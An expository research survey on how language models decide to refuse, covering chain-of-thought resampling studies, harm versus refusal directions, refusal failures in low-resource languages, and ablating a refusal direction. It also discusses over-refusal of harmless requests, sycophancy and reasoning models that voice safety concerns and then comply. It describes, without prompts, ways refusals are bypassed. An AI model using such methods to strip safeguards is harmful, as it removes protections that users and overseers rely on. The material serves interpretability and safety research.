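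This removes much of the incentive for the shortcut that made earlier alignment shallow. When a refusal phrase was enough to count as a correct response, training had little left to improve after the first few words. Under the new reward, a stock apology scores poorly, and a good answer often differs from a poor one in details that come much later. Young proved that training doesn't act on positions after the harm is settled. Since any part of an answer can affect how far it helps a wrongdoer, the proof gives some reason to expect deeper changes here.

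To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, identical except for their safety training, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They sampled four answers to each prompt and had a reasoning model grade them. Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It also made the safe answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. A comparison of o3 and GPT-5 gave similar results, though the two models differ in many other ways.

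Judging the answer also changes which context matters. A hotel supervisor who wants a warning notice about cleaning products can get one without proving who she is, because a list of products never to mix adds little to what the labels say. Someone who wants precise quantities for producing gas from those products might get only general safety advice, whatever reason they give. The model doesn't have to infer as much about the user's character, so its refusals may depend less on what users say about themselves. This is compatible with judgment, since it may be wise to give little weight to a claim one can't check. Under OpenAI's policy, context can still count against the user, and the model should withhold even general information it would otherwise provide if someone states a clear intention to cause harm.

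### Judgment as a stated aim

Since 2024 OpenAI has published a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it announced a major revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with the hope that models will "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Minimizing harm, one of the revision's five core values, includes both staying within firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

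OpenAI wants to avoid two opposite mistakes, described in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shows what the second mistake can look like. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the approved answer supplies one and mentions the heavy regulation, while the disapproved answer requires the user to address the ethics of selling tobacco first. On this account, good judgment includes knowing when a moral concern is not a reason to withhold help.

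Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act and why, goes further in favouring judgment over rules, although it keeps a few hard constraints that no context can override. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI defends explicit rules partly on the grounds that a model has access to the current conversation but rarely to information about the user's full situation, what the user will do with an answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. It also argues that rules make behaviour predictable and give the public something definite to dispute, and that intelligence doesn't by itself settle which trade-offs between values are right.

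All of this is evidence of what developers want. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec. In March the company had given four reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it can't cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI wrote that deliberative alignment helps with this last problem but doesn't completely solve it.

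The last reason is close to the reflex hypothesis. A model that had learned to apologise at alarming words would produce the right outputs for most of its training examples, but for an unintended reason. Compliance tests have trouble ruling this out. OpenAI has released a suite of test scenarios based on the Spec and reports broad improvement across successive models, but a model with enough well-tuned triggers could also do well on a modest number of representative cases. Models have fallen short even when measured by outcomes alone. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, citing an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

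### Whether the written reasoning changes the outcome

If a model decides to refuse before it starts to reason, its reasoning doesn't affect the decision. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested this by having models reason about the same request several times and checking whether different chains of thought led to different outcomes.

They used four open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model, in this case on about 800,000 samples of DeepSeek-R1's output. DeepSeek documented no separate safety training for either. Qwen3-8B was distilled from a larger Qwen model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, and its safety training included deliberative alignment.

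The researchers collected 1,946 prompts from five existing test sets, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For the outcome comparison, they added 500 more borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, giving up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific and convincing compliance. It was given the request and the answer, but not the reasoning.

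The comparison uses the standard deviation of these scores, which measures their spread. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt for which a model has written two chains of thought. Every answer that follows the first chain scores 0, and every answer that follows the second scores 1. Across both chains, the scores average 0.5 and each lies 0.5 from the average, so the spread is 0.5. Within either chain, all the scores are the same, so the spread is 0. The prompt alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, but adding the chain makes it perfectly predictable. If the outcome had nothing to do with the chain, fixing the chain would leave the spread about the same.

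| Model | Average score | Average spread, same prompt | Average spread, same prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread in all four models. The design works like a randomised experiment because the prompt stayed the same and chance determined which chain a model wrote. If a model decided entirely while reading the prompt, that decision could not explain why one chain ends in help and another in refusal.

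However, part of the reduction comes from small samples. Suppose we draw five answers from each of five chains, the chains have no influence, and one of the 25 answers complies by luck. The spread across all 25 is about 0.20. The chain with the compliant answer has a spread of 0.40 and the other four have none, so the average within chains is 0.08. The spread has fallen by about 60% even though the reasoning had no effect. The average falls of 38% to 49% in the three distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The fall in GPT-OSS-20B was 93%, which is too large to explain this way.

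For the distilled Llama model, individual prompts provide better evidence. On one request for help with identity theft, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of five chains. All ten answers fully complied for two of the chains and all ten refused for the other three, a split too consistent to be due to chance.

These results are compatible with the finding in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that a classifier can usually predict the outcome before any reasoning appears, because most requests in such tests are easy. Before the researchers fixed the chain, the average spread for GPT-OSS-20B was only 0.045, which means that for most prompts the model did the same thing whatever reasoning it wrote. A classifier can be right about nearly all of those prompts. The chain makes a difference on the minority of requests for which the outcome is open, where a judgment would matter most.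 Consistency also doesn't show that the model decided early. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide while reasoning and reach the same conclusion every time.

### Where in the reasoning the outcome forms

A chain of thought can control the outcome without containing any real deliberation, for instance if a single phrase in it determines the result. To find out where the outcome formed, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts for each of two models, all ones where the chain clearly determined the result. They split each chain into sentences and had the model finish ten times from the prompt alone, ten times from the prompt plus the first sentence, ten times from the prompt plus the first two sentences, and so on. The outcome is settled at the point where the ten results begin to agree.

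In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement grew gradually during the reasoning, but in the distilled Llama model it came early, in many cases after a single sentence. People don't usually settle a hard question in their first sentence of thought, and the researchers note that a reasoning model working on a math problem builds towards its answer over many sentences.

They tested those first sentences by giving each one to the distilled Llama model and letting it continue 15 times. For the identity theft request, one opening was a statement that someone is asking how to commit the crime, and the model refused every time, for an average score of 0.00. Another opening was a question about how someone might commit the crime, and the average score after it was 0.98. The same two openings produced averages of 0.13 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model. Results were similar for other requests, although some openings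 left the outcome uncertain.

This looks much more like a trigger than deliberation. Neither opening contains information about who is asking, what they will do with the answer or how much damage it could cause, so the change in outcome fails Pylyshyn's condition that a change must make sense. The request also stays in the prompt throughout, so a model that was weighing it could notice at the second or tenth sentence that the user had asked for help with a crime, whatever the first sentence was about. The distilled model seldom recovered.

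The openings differ in meaning, which may well explain the effect. The first draws attention to a person making a request, and a refusal is directed at a person, while the second presents a puzzle to solve. But this difference doesn't make the effect reasonable, because the model had the same information about the user in both cases and the opening changed only how prominent that information was. Pylyshyn excluded shifts of attention for the same reason.

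Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be partly responsible. A model that learns by imitating another's reasoning could acquire the form of deliberation without its full function. Two models with the same teacher behaved similarly, which fits this idea because both could have inherited the same associations between openings and outcomes, but the researchers did not test the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They also cannot say that training alone explains the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, because it is a larger model. However, GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four with deliberative alignment, and the only one whose refusals form gradually. In all four models, removing a refusal direction disabled refusal less reliably than in models that do not write out their reasoning.

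Gradual agreement fits the judgment view, but it doesn't mean that the reasoning is good. One prompt in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment was a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. Of the five reasoning chains the model wrote, two led to compliance and three to refusal, with hardly any variation within each chain. The facts were the same every time, but the considerations that came up in the reasoning depended partly on chance, and the verdict followed from them. Both a reflex in the strict sense and a reliable judge would have produced the same result on every attempt.

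The same inconsistency appears with more harmful requests. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a version of deliberative alignment to train six small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from larger ones. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a model had failed on a single attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, so skipped reasoning does not explain most of the failures.

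Pathmanathan and Huang trace the failures to behavior left over from before the models were trained to reason about safety. Measured by KL divergence averaged over a whole response, the trained model was closer to its starting version when it gave an unsafe response than when it gave a safe one. The internal activations had the same pattern, and the researchers used it to select, from eight responses, the one that least resembled the starting model. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of test prompts, though it somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge. The method still helped after reinforcement learning.

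These models may have learned to judge, but unreliably. Alternatively, an old habit of complying may compete with a new habit of writing about policy, with the stronger habit at the time determining the response, much as Millière would predict. The evidence from the activations slightly favours the second reading, because it connects failures to the older habit rather than to a mistake in weighing the case. However, the models are small and learned by imitation, which is also how the distilled models in the previous experiments became sensitive to first sentences.

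### Concerns that are voiced and then ignored

Millière anticipated that critics would answer his argument by pointing to reasoning models, and he tested DeepSeek-R1 with prompts that set helpfulness against harmlessness. R1's chain of thought sometimes included a reminder to check for safety problems or avoid reinforcing stereotypes, but R1 then gave the harmful answer anyway. Millière describes this as lip service to safety, with little effect on what follows. In another case, R1 reasoned that it should refuse but still produced the objectionable text while assessing it. R1 was among the best models of its time at general reasoning, so he concludes that skill in reasoning does not automatically bring skill in weighing norms. In a related pattern, called the refusal cliff, a model's internal signs of refusal drop suddenly at the end of its reasoning.

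He argues that genuine deliberation about norms would require at least four things. The model must reliably detect when norms conflict, even in unfamiliar situations. It must assess how relevant and strong each norm is in the circumstances, considering how severe, immediate and widespread the consequences might be. It must resolve the conflict by weighing these considerations according to some principle. Finally, its actions must match its conclusion.

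The measurements by Yamaguchi and colleagues partly answer this objection. The chain of thought influences whether a model refuses, and in GPT-OSS-20B it determines the outcome almost completely, which is good evidence on the last of Millière's requirements. His examples came from R1, which learned to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B specifically to reason about safety policy. A disconnect between reasoning and action in R1 therefore need not carry over to GPT-OSS-20B.

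But a chain of thought can affect the answer even if the safety concern in it does not. The experiment fixes every word of the chain, including the opening, the description of the task and any statement of what the model is about to do, so it cannot show which of these mattered. In the distilled Llama model, the opening sentence evidently mattered a great deal, so a later remark about safety might have had no effect. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model, because its reasoning could control its answer even if the concerns it expresses have no effect.

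This method leaves Millière's other requirements largely untested. Resampling measures how much the outcome depends on the text of the reasoning, not whether the model noticed the right conflict or weighed it sensibly. Millière reports mixed results for o1, the first model with deliberative alignment. It did better than the ordinary model GPT-4o against the most effective jailbreak techniques in one standard test, but still failed 28% of the time. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. These figures describe a model from 2024. They also don't show whether o1 judged badly or didn't judge at all, since a model that weighs what it is told can be misled by false information.

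### Varying the facts

The judgment view predicts that a refusal should change when a fact relevant to harm changes and the request stays the same. None of these experiments tests this directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the prompt constant and varied the reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled repeatedly from identical prompts. Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing context with the pair of messages they gave to o3, but they varied the wording and kept the information constant, and the refusal changed when it should have stayed the same.

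Nguyen and colleagues found more encouraging results on harmless requests that look dangerous. Training with written reasons almost eliminated mistaken refusals in Gemma-2-9B but helped much less in Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained this way can therefore learn to disregard alarming words, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

Resampling could make the missing test more informative than a count of refusals. Researchers could ask GPT-OSS-20B the question about cleaning products with and without the fact that the user trains hotel staff, and sample many chains of thought for each version. If the model's refusals are judgments, it should help more often when the fact is included. Researchers could then delete the sentences that mention the fact from the chains of thought and let the model continue from there. This would show whether the fact was a reason for the answer or the model had only mentioned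 it.

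## The case that a judgment of harm feeds a separate refusal response

The reflex and judgment views both treat refusal as a single process. A third view holds that the model first assesses how harmful a request is, using the wording, the user's explanation and anything else relevant in the prompt, and that a later, narrower process then determines whether that assessment leads to a refusal.

Card payments work roughly this way. One program estimates the chance of fraud from the customer's history, the location and the amount, and the shop's terminal declines the card if it receives a certain code. The terminal has no access to the customer's history. If the code gets lost, the payment goes through even if the program estimated a high chance of fraud.

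On this mixed view, stock apologies and sensitivity to context can both be real, because they belong to different stages.

### Four combinations

If assessment and refusal are separate, either can occur without the other. The question about cleaning products and poisonous gas illustrates the possibilities.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| It represents the request as harmful | Someone who wants to hurt a neighbour gets an apology | The same person gets an answer, although the model's activations resemble those for other dangerous requests |
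| It represents the request as harmless | A hotel supervisor gets an apology, although the activations resemble those for everyday requests | The supervisor gets her warning notice |

If a model assessed harm and refused in a single process, it would rarely answer requests it represented as harmful or refuse requests it represented as harmless. If the mixed view is right, both should happen regularly.

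The rows describe how the model represents a request, and that representation may be wrong. If a model answers a dangerous request because it mistook it for an innocent one, the error is in its assessment rather than its refusal process. A model that recognised the danger and answered anyway could produce the same output, so researchers look for the difference in the activations.

### Two positions in the prompt

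Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when these tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at them. They compared the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has read the complete instruction by both positions, so a difference between them reflects what it has done with the request rather than how much of it the model had read.

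The researchers used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and plain requests with no jailbreaks. In most cases a model refuses what is harmful and answers what is harmless, so an activation that separates the two groups could be encoding either harm or refusal. The informative cases are the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Zhao and colleagues used the correct cases to fix two reference clusters, then checked which cluster each mistake fell into. One version of their score for an activation h is

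s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the activation and each cluster. Cosine similarity is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive s means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

If a position encodes harm, s should be positive for harmful requests that the model answered and negative for harmless ones that it refused. If the position encodes the coming refusal, the signs should be reversed. Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern at the end of the instruction and the second at the end of the prompt. They also tried neighbouring positions, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where the sign of s matched harmfulness for both kinds of request in all the models.

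Models tend to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. A detector of alarming words would group these requests with the harmful ones, but at the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of the wrongly refused requests were closer to those of other harmless requests. So the model seems to have had better information about these requests than its refusals suggest.

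*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the second pattern. The end of the prompt might also encode harm, but wrongly. A model could represent a request as harmful at the end of the instruction, represent it as harmless a few tokens later, and answer for that reason. Clustering can't rule this out because it only shows which activations are similar, so Zhao and colleagues intervened on the activations.

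### Changing the answer about harm

The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction. Adding it to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse. But *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had already reported that adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so this result alone doesn't show that the harmfulness direction represents harm.

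The harm and refusal directions differ geometrically, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separable directions for the two in five model families, but the separation varied by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions were most alike in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

Zhao and colleagues devised a reply inversion test to separate the effects of the two directions. They give the model a user's request and ask it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Models normally refuse harmful requests, but in this test the model should answer "Certainly" if the request is harmful and "No" if it is harmless.

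The usual answer for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The usual answer for a harmful request is "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No".

Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produced "No". Taken literally, that answer means the request is harmless, the opposite of what a direction for harm should produce. The answer makes sense if the refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal, such as "No".

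When the researchers posted a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on LessWrong, a reader objected that a model that says "No" here has answered the question, not declined to answer it. If the refusal direction produces only the word, it may not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. They suspect that training teaches models to use certain tokens to refuse, and that the direction elicits those tokens directly. They added that when the model isn't instructed to choose between "Certainly" and "No", steering may make it ignore the question and decline, or it may still answer something like "No".

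On this account, the second stage is very shallow, closer to a habit of producing certain words than to a decision not to help. But the account also weakens the evidence from half of the test. If the refusal direction pushes straight towards "No", the answer for a harmless request would stay at "No" even if the same push had made the model represent the request as somewhat harmful. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem. That direction makes refusals more likely on ordinary requests, but in the test it moved the answer away from a refusal word. A general push towards refusing cannot explain both effects.

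Attempts to repeat this stronger half have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that pushing activations along a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in a first attempt on Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter attempt on Llama, which matched the strength of the push and used random directions as a control, reversed none and moved the answers towards "safe". The test supports a separate representation of harm in some models, but it hasn't established one in every model where researchers can compute a harm direction.

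### Whether harm drives refusal

The mixed view is right only if the assessment of harm also causes the refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined this link in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features that mattered for refusal were specific to one kind of harm, such as violence or drugs, while others were common to refusals of every kind.

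Suppressing the harm features also suppressed the refusal features, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. Harm features therefore partly drive refusal features in these two models. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, as one would expect if many kinds of assessment lead to one response.

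In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for attention heads that connect the two stages. Attention heads are the units within a layer that carry information between tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, a head in the middle layers starts a signal towards refusal, and later heads strengthen it. Disabling the middle-layer head weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. But disabling it left all 30 sampled refusals in Phi unchanged, so the connection must also run through other parts of the model.

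The two stages also seem to have different origins. Ai2, a research institute, publishes versions of its OLMo-3 model from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could track when each representation appeared. The directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text formed during pre-training, and fine-tuning rotated them once by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. Developers appear to have added a refusal response to a model that could already represent right and wrong.

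*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harm. Changing whether a model refuses or accepts a request seems to leave most of its assessment of harm in place.

### The same request in another language

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. They may understand that language too poorly to recognise the harm, or they may recognise it and still not refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, investigated this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They translated harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language.

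In the middle of the network, the harm directions for different languages were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 at most. This change was also much larger in the last layers than in the early ones, probably in part because activations as a whole are unusually large in the final layer.

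The researchers used two interventions to test how the stages were linked. When they added the harm direction once, in a middle layer, the model's internal preference for a refusal token rose there, then faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When they added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). It refused only 4% of harmless requests under the same treatment, and adding a random direction of equal size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm signal leads to refusal, but in this model the effect has to build up while the model writes.

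The late layers behave differently across languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten sub-networks most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were. Kompella and Mahajan present this only as a candidate explanation for why refusal fails in one language and not another. They found a similar loss of overlap in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but tested the gradual build-up of refusal only in Sarvam.

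*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harm direction taken from the first group still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, where guessing would give 0.5.

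However, the harm scores were lower in the languages with little text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 1. In Yoruba, they score about 4 and −1. The direction separates the two groups equally well in both languages, but the model refuses harmful requests only in English. The experiments fit this explanation. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, though some requests still got an answer, and languages with less text needed more of it.

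Because the scores are lower, these may not be failures of action alone. The information about harm is present, but it reaches the refusal process in a weaker form. Sarvam may have a milder version of the same problem, since its harm direction was considerably stronger in English than in any of the Indian languages. Aziz and colleagues took their harm direction from the final token and found that removing that direction reduced refusals, so it may combine the harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues found at separate positions.

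### Refusals that disappear before the answer

In some reasoning models, the signs of a coming refusal last through nearly all of the chain of thought and vanish just before the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) named this the refusal cliff in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They detected it with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained the probe on the final-token activations of 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to everyday ones. The probe estimates the probability that the model will refuse, called the refusal score, and was more than 95% accurate on new examples.

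The researchers then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, such as the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's score for a harmful request rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. But it fell sharply in the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the safety tests, the score fell little or not at all at that point, and in such models it sometimes rose.

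Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that lower the score. Disabling about 3% of heads brought the rate of successful attacks below 10% in poorly aligned models. Kompella and Mahajan found that attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B also works against refusal. When they halved its effect, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. In both studies, a process that could have produced a refusal was already present, but another part of the model suppressed it.

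Yin and colleagues describe the high score before the cliff as an intention to refuse, but the probe could have learned to detect harm, refusal or both, because every refusal in its training data answered a harmful request and every normal answer followed a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues needed the model's mistakes to separate the two, and the probe's training data contained none.

The score probably reflects perceived harm, at least partly. Yin and colleagues found a refusal cliff in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the same model often settled whether it would help or refuse in its first sentence of reasoning. If it had usually committed to helping by then, a high score much later can hardly reflect an intention to refuse. More likely, the model kept representing the request as harmful while it worked towards an answer. This is an inference, because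 the two groups used different prompts, but it would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 voiced safety concerns and then ignored them in Millière's tests.

### What a linear probe can show

Zhao and colleagues use a model's "belief" about harm as shorthand for the cluster that an activation falls into, but a probe can find a pattern that the model never uses. Activations contain thousands of numbers, so with a modest set of examples, some combination of them will separate almost any two groups. Frank found that probes could reach 100% accuracy at detecting politically sensitive questions, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. When Frank left one category of question out of training and tested on it, the probes trained on correct labels stayed between 91% and 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

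Even a genuine signal may not determine what the model does. Frank compared four models on politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Probes detected the sensitive topics with at least 93.8% accuracy in all four, yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a related problem in guard models, which screen text and label it safe or unsafe. When an attacker disguised harmful content, a probe could recover the harmful content from a guard's activations even though the guard labelled the text safe. It remains unknown whether the process that produced the label could use that information, because information can be present at one point in a network without being available where the decision is made.

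A direction is more likely to represent a judgment if changing it changes what the model says about harm, and changing the harmfulness direction has had this effect in several models. Pylyshyn's condition also requires the signal to respond sensibly to relevant facts. It should fall when the hotel supervisor explains what the notice is for and stay the same when she adds something irrelevant. Frank found that the same keyword produced different internal scores in different framings, which is some evidence of this sensitivity, but those scores tracked political sensitivity rather than harm. Zhao and colleagues compared different requests instead of varying the facts around a single one. They have good evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal, but the claim that this representation draws widely on context is still largely an assumption.

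### Encapsulated or only weakly connected

These failures could have two causes. The refusal process might be encapsulated from the model's assessment of harm, or it might have access to that assessment through a connection that is too weak or too easily blocked. Encapsulation in Fodor's sense requires rigid limits, and most of the limits here are not rigid. Strengthening the harm signal restored refusals in many languages, and disabling a few attention heads restored them in reasoning models. Refusal looks weakly connected to the model's assessment of harm.

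A weak connection to a single signal can't be the whole explanation, though. If models refused only when the harm score crossed a threshold, a high threshold would explain why they answer some harmful requests, and a low one would explain why they refuse some harmless ones. No single threshold explains both when the answered harmful requests score higher than the refused harmless ones, which is roughly what Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction. Something besides that score must affect refusal. It could be random variation or a direct response to alarming words, working alongside the assessment of harm. If it is a response to alarming words, refusal would be partly a reflex even in a model with a good representation of harm.

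Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what refusal draws on in OLMo-3-7B. The experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. Copying activations from one request into the model's processing of the other shifts two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. Repeating this with only the k most important moral directions shows how much of each shift depends on them:

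R(k) = shift from copying k moral directions / shift from copying everything

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| R for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Including more moral directions kept shifting moral judgment further, but refusal stopped at about a quarter of its full shift. Copying a single harm direction produced a refusal shift of 0.33, so the wider moral content added nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and is unaffected by most of what the model represents about right and wrong. If so, refusal would be fairly strongly encapsulated from the model's moral knowledge.

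The evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. With 42 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a closely related comparison of the two signals ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the gap could be due to chance. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of the tests, which makes it an odd model for studying refusal. The harm direction accounted for only a third of the shift in refusal, so most of what refusal depends on in this model is still unidentified.

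Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in moral judgment, while harm alone accounted for 0.59. Refusal in that model seems to use moral information about as broadly as judgment does. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and was inconclusive. Safety training therefore does not always produce a narrow second stage.

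A narrow second stage would not necessarily make the whole system a reflex. A refusal process that responds only to an assessment of harm can still produce sensible decisions if that assessment takes account of who is asking and why. But the process could not respond to a reason unrelated to harm, such as a developer's rule against discussing a competitor's products. A model that refuses on those grounds must have some other route to refusal.

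In GPT-OSS-20B, the written reasoning can also affect whether the model refuses, at least on the few requests tested. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the model's reasoning with an argument that the request was dangerous, and the model refused seven out of seven harmless requests. Given an argument that the request was innocent, it answered six of ten harmful requests that it had consistently refused, and five of the same ten on a second attempt. The experiment didn't include text with an equally confident conclusion but no reasons, so we can't tell whether the model was responding to the arguments or only to their conclusion.

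## What removing a single direction from the model shows

Experiments on separate stages of refusal rely heavily on a technique from 2024. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues largely ended refusal in 13 chat models by deleting one direction from each model's activations. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers took this as a sign that the mechanism is simple. Neither intervention shows what normally activates the direction, which is where a reflex and a judgment would differ. Refusal could therefore still be a judgment, even though a response that one direction can turn on and off sounds like a reflex.

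### The 2024 experiment

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. All had open weights, so researchers could read and change their activations, and none wrote a chain of thought before answering. Some had learned to refuse through training on preferences between answers, and others by imitating example answers.

For each model, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests and, separately, over a set of harmless ones. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get the refusal direction.

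Individual requests also differ in topic, length and phrasing, but most of those differences cancel out in the averages, leaving whatever distinguishes the two groups as a whole.

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along this direction. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ · x is the dot product, which measures how far x extends along r̂. The arithmetic is easy to follow in two dimensions. Let r̂ be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 0). The dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the component along the refusal direction is 3. As a pair of numbers, that component is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4).

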